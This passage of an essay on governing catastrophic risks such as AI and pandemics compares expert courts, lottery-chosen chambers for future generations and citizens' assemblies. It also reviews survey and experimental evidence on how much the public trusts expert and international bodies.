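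Suppose the question is whether to allow research that makes a flu virus spread more easily. One side would explain how the work could help with vaccines, and the other would bring up past laboratory accidents. A juror who knows no virology could still notice that one side keeps avoiding a question about leaks. Each side also has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. In an ordinary assembly, the citizens have to rely on the organisers to leave out nothing important.

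The format rewards experts who perform well, as real courts reward good barristers, and presenting two sides as equals can make a fringe opinion look as respectable as a consensus. The court could tell jurors how many specialists hold each view. But on AI, that count would depend on who qualifies as a specialist, and the jury would also need help to settle that question.

### Speaking for people not yet born

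*Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Tyler John, suggests a legislative chamber, chosen by lottery, to represent people who do not exist yet and so cannot be selected themselves. Elected politicians have to satisfy current voters, but members chosen by lottery do not face re-election, so they can support a policy whose benefits arrive in 80 years.

The chamber's members would still belong to the present generation, with jobs and pensions to protect. The chamber could tie part of their pay to the verdict of another assembly 30 years later, though this might be a weak incentive for members over 60. Telling members to deliberate as if they lived in the future may also help. In the Japanese town of Yahaba in 2015, researchers asked some groups of residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. Those groups gave more priority to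 difficult long-term projects than groups who spoke for themselves. But the trial was small, and the residents were not writing laws.

Knowing what future people would want is harder than caring about them. They would presumably want to avoid extinction, but they might resent a ban that had delayed a cure by fifty years. Two sincere representatives of future people could disagree about an AI training run just as two experts do, and nobody from the future can correct either of them.

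### Who briefs the citizens, and what they can authorise

Someone has to choose the experts who brief an assembly, which again raises the question of who chooses that person. In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised and partly funded the assembly, gave the main introduction to AI. By the end, members had a more favourable view of AI on average, and one of their proposals asked for lasting research funding for institutions including EPFL. This need not mean that anyone misled them. People may have good reasons to like a technology more after learning about it, and members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But that score is weak evidence of neutrality, because members could not compare the briefing with those that other experts might have given.

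Organisers could make that comparison themselves. They could split an assembly in half, have one group of experts choose the speakers for one half and an opposing group choose them for the other, and record each half's conclusions before the two met. If the conclusions were similar, the choice of speakers probably mattered little. A simpler safeguard is to let members call witnesses themselves, although they could only call people they had heard of.

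The same difficulty affects the reply to people who think the public is too ignorant or fearful to judge risk. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance* argues that deliberation can reduce the effect of distorted perceptions of risk, so the decision need not be left to experts. That is plausible if the briefing is fair, but a slanted one could replace one distortion with another.

Assemblies are also slow. The Global Assembly met for 11 weeks after months of recruitment, while an outbreak can double in size in a few days. Assemblies therefore can't manage an emergency, but they can set the threshold for an emergency stop beforehand and judge afterwards whether the experts kept to it. An assembly that met every two years could revise the threshold as technology changed.

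The hardest objection to answer is that a few hundred people can't authorise anything on behalf of billions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that other citizens have no good reason to defer to an assembly, because they did not choose its members and can't remove them, and because after weeks of study the members no longer think like the public they came from.

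Ireland dealt with this by letting the voters decide. In 2017, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted to allow abortion regardless of the reason. Parliament then held a referendum in 2018 on removing the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters agreed. But in March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that came out of a later assembly. These defeats show that an assembly's support can't replace a popular vote, though they don't prove that the assembly misjudged the public, because the government had changed its wording.

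No world referendum exists to complete the process for a global body. A global assembly can report what a varied group of people concluded after hearing the evidence, but it can't consent for everyone else. Its report is useful advice about *k*, and better than an expert's guess about what the public values.

### When people want experts to decide

Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy by asking people what they would accept. For *Bring in the Experts?* (2022), the political scientist Eri Bertsou used a 2017 online survey of 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece. Each person saw two ways of making policy on one issue and picked the one they thought was better. The survey randomly varied who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out, so Bertsou could isolate the effect of each.

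People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process when independent experts designed the policy instead of the national government. They were also 9 points more likely to choose it when experts carried out the policy instead of a parliamentary committee. For the final decision, experts did no better or worse than a vote in parliament, while a referendum added about 5 points. On climate change, experts added 18 points for design, 18 for implementation and 7.5 for the final decision.

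Bertsou also asked about security and counter-terrorism, another technical subject with lives at stake, and people had no significant preference for experts as decision-makers. Climate may therefore be a special case, and the result there may not extend to giving experts binding power over AI or pandemics.

The words "independent experts" also let each person imagine experts they would trust. Kahan and colleagues found that people judge expertise partly by whether they agree with the conclusion, so some of this support would probably disappear once a panel had named members and findings. Some of it may not be about expertise at all, because the preference for experts appeared among people with medium or low trust in politics, who may mainly have wanted someone other than a politician. *Why do people like technocrats? (2024)* treats expertise and independence from parties as separate qualities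 because a technocrat can be popular for either.

A 2025 Swiss survey suggests that people can trust scientists with AI without wanting them to govern it. In the survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, but only 17% thought independent bodies, such as expert committees and campaign groups, should bear the main responsibility for governing it. Another 31% chose the Swiss government, 7% international organisations and 6% technology companies, while 27% didn't know. Only about one in ten of the people invited responded. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew asked about governments, so its survey provides little evidence about attitudes to scientists.

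### What raises confidence in an international body

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested whether people care more about how an international organisation works or about what it achieves. It surveyed 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some read one sentence of praise for an organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group gave a rating without reading anything. The experiment covered the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund. The table gives the average rise in confidence across all three, with the statements as worded for the UN's security work.

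| Quality | Statement about procedure | Rise | Statement about results | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Meets in public | 0.43 | Strengthens democracy in affected countries | 0.53 |
| Technocratic | Responds on time | 0.46 | Takes effective action | 0.37 |
| Fair | Gives all countries an equal say | 0.26 | Benefits everyone equally | 0.38 |

All six statements raised confidence. The three about procedure raised it by an average of 0.38 points and the three about results by 0.43, so people seem to care about both. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, which makes most of the ranking unreliable. A gain of half a point out of ten from a single sentence is about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund.

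The statement about technocratic procedure described speed and did not mention experts, so the result shows that people like a prompt organisation but not whether they like one run by scientists. None of the statements mentioned how an organisation chooses its staff.

*Communication about authority and purpose* reports a later experiment in which information about an organisation's procedure and performance affected opinions more than information about how much authority it has or its purpose. If this holds for expert bodies, the public may care less than political theorists do about whether a body's power is advisory or binding. A founder could then win approval for far-reaching powers by advertising open meetings, so there is good reason not to treat approval as sufficient.

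People may even prefer international bodies with binding power. *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports a survey in which people chose between versions of the UN that varied in nine ways, including who sits in it and who can veto its decisions. The survey covered 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019, according to the researchers' Good Authority article, *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*. Respondents favoured making decisions on important environmental and economic matters binding on every country. The least popular option in all six countries was binding only the countries that agreed to each decision.

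Respondents also wanted a more democratic UN. They liked adding a second chamber, especially a directly elected one, but the researchers did not include a chamber of experts as an option. Self-interest also mattered. Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support their own countries' veto, while respondents elsewhere disliked the veto. People may therefore support a strong global body partly because they expect it to bind other countries.

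Publicity may do more to defend public support for an organisation than to increase it. In 2021, Ghassim ran experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries about the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Criticism from governments and protesters reduced support somewhat, depending on the organisation. The organisations' own statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, but they generally offset the effect of the criticism. This seems to conflict with the finding that one sentence of praise raises confidence, but people may discount praise that comes from the organisation itself. If so, an expert panel would gain little by calling itself independent, and more by preparing a good answer for governments that say it isn't.

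### Approval and the right to rule

Even overwhelming approval would not give a body normative legitimacy. *EJIL: Talk!'s New Oxford/Dublin research* reports majority support worldwide for a democratic world government limited to global issues. Support averaged 75% in countries that are partly free or not free, and was lower in free ones. This support does not give such a government the right to rule even the people who favored it. They answered a question about an imaginary institution, and some may have been comparing it with their own government.

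The samples also leave people out. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg used an online panel in the Philippines when only a little over 40% of the population was online. The people the panel missed were probably poorer, and poor people often have the least protection in a catastrophe.

People who say they would accept a hypothetical body may change their minds when a real one makes a costly decision. Before a Swiss referendum in June 2021, polls showed majority support for a law to cut carbon emissions that would have raised the price of petrol and flights. After a campaign about those costs, 51.6% voted against it. Bertsou deliberately didn't tell respondents what each process would decide, to learn what they thought of the process itself. Other researchers have found that people tend to call a process fair when they like the result, so support for a real body would depend partly on whether people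 liked its recent decisions.

A founder can test for this by asking about real decisions and comparing the people who liked them with those who did not. Suppose opinion on a panel's latest decision is evenly split, and 60% of the public accepts the panel's right to make it. Acceptance could be 65% among people who liked the decision and 55% among those who disliked it, or it could be 95% and 25%. If only a fifth of the public liked the next decision, overall acceptance would fall to 57% in the first case and 39% in the second.
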